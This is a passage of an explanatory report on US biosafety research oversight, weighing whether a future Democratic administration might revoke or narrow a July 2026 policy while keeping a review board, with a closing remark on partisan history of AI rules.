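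A Democratic president could revoke the July 2026 policy in January 2029 without Congress's approval, and scientists' complaints about its vague definitions would provide a reason. A Democrat would be less likely to abandon oversight altogether. Biden's policy expanded it, and most Democrats present at the Senate committee's 2025 vote supported a review board with the power to block funding. A Democratic administration might keep a review body and narrow the ban, which could answer some of both Gronvall's and Lipsitch's objections. The parties have no comparable history of tightening each other's rules on AI.
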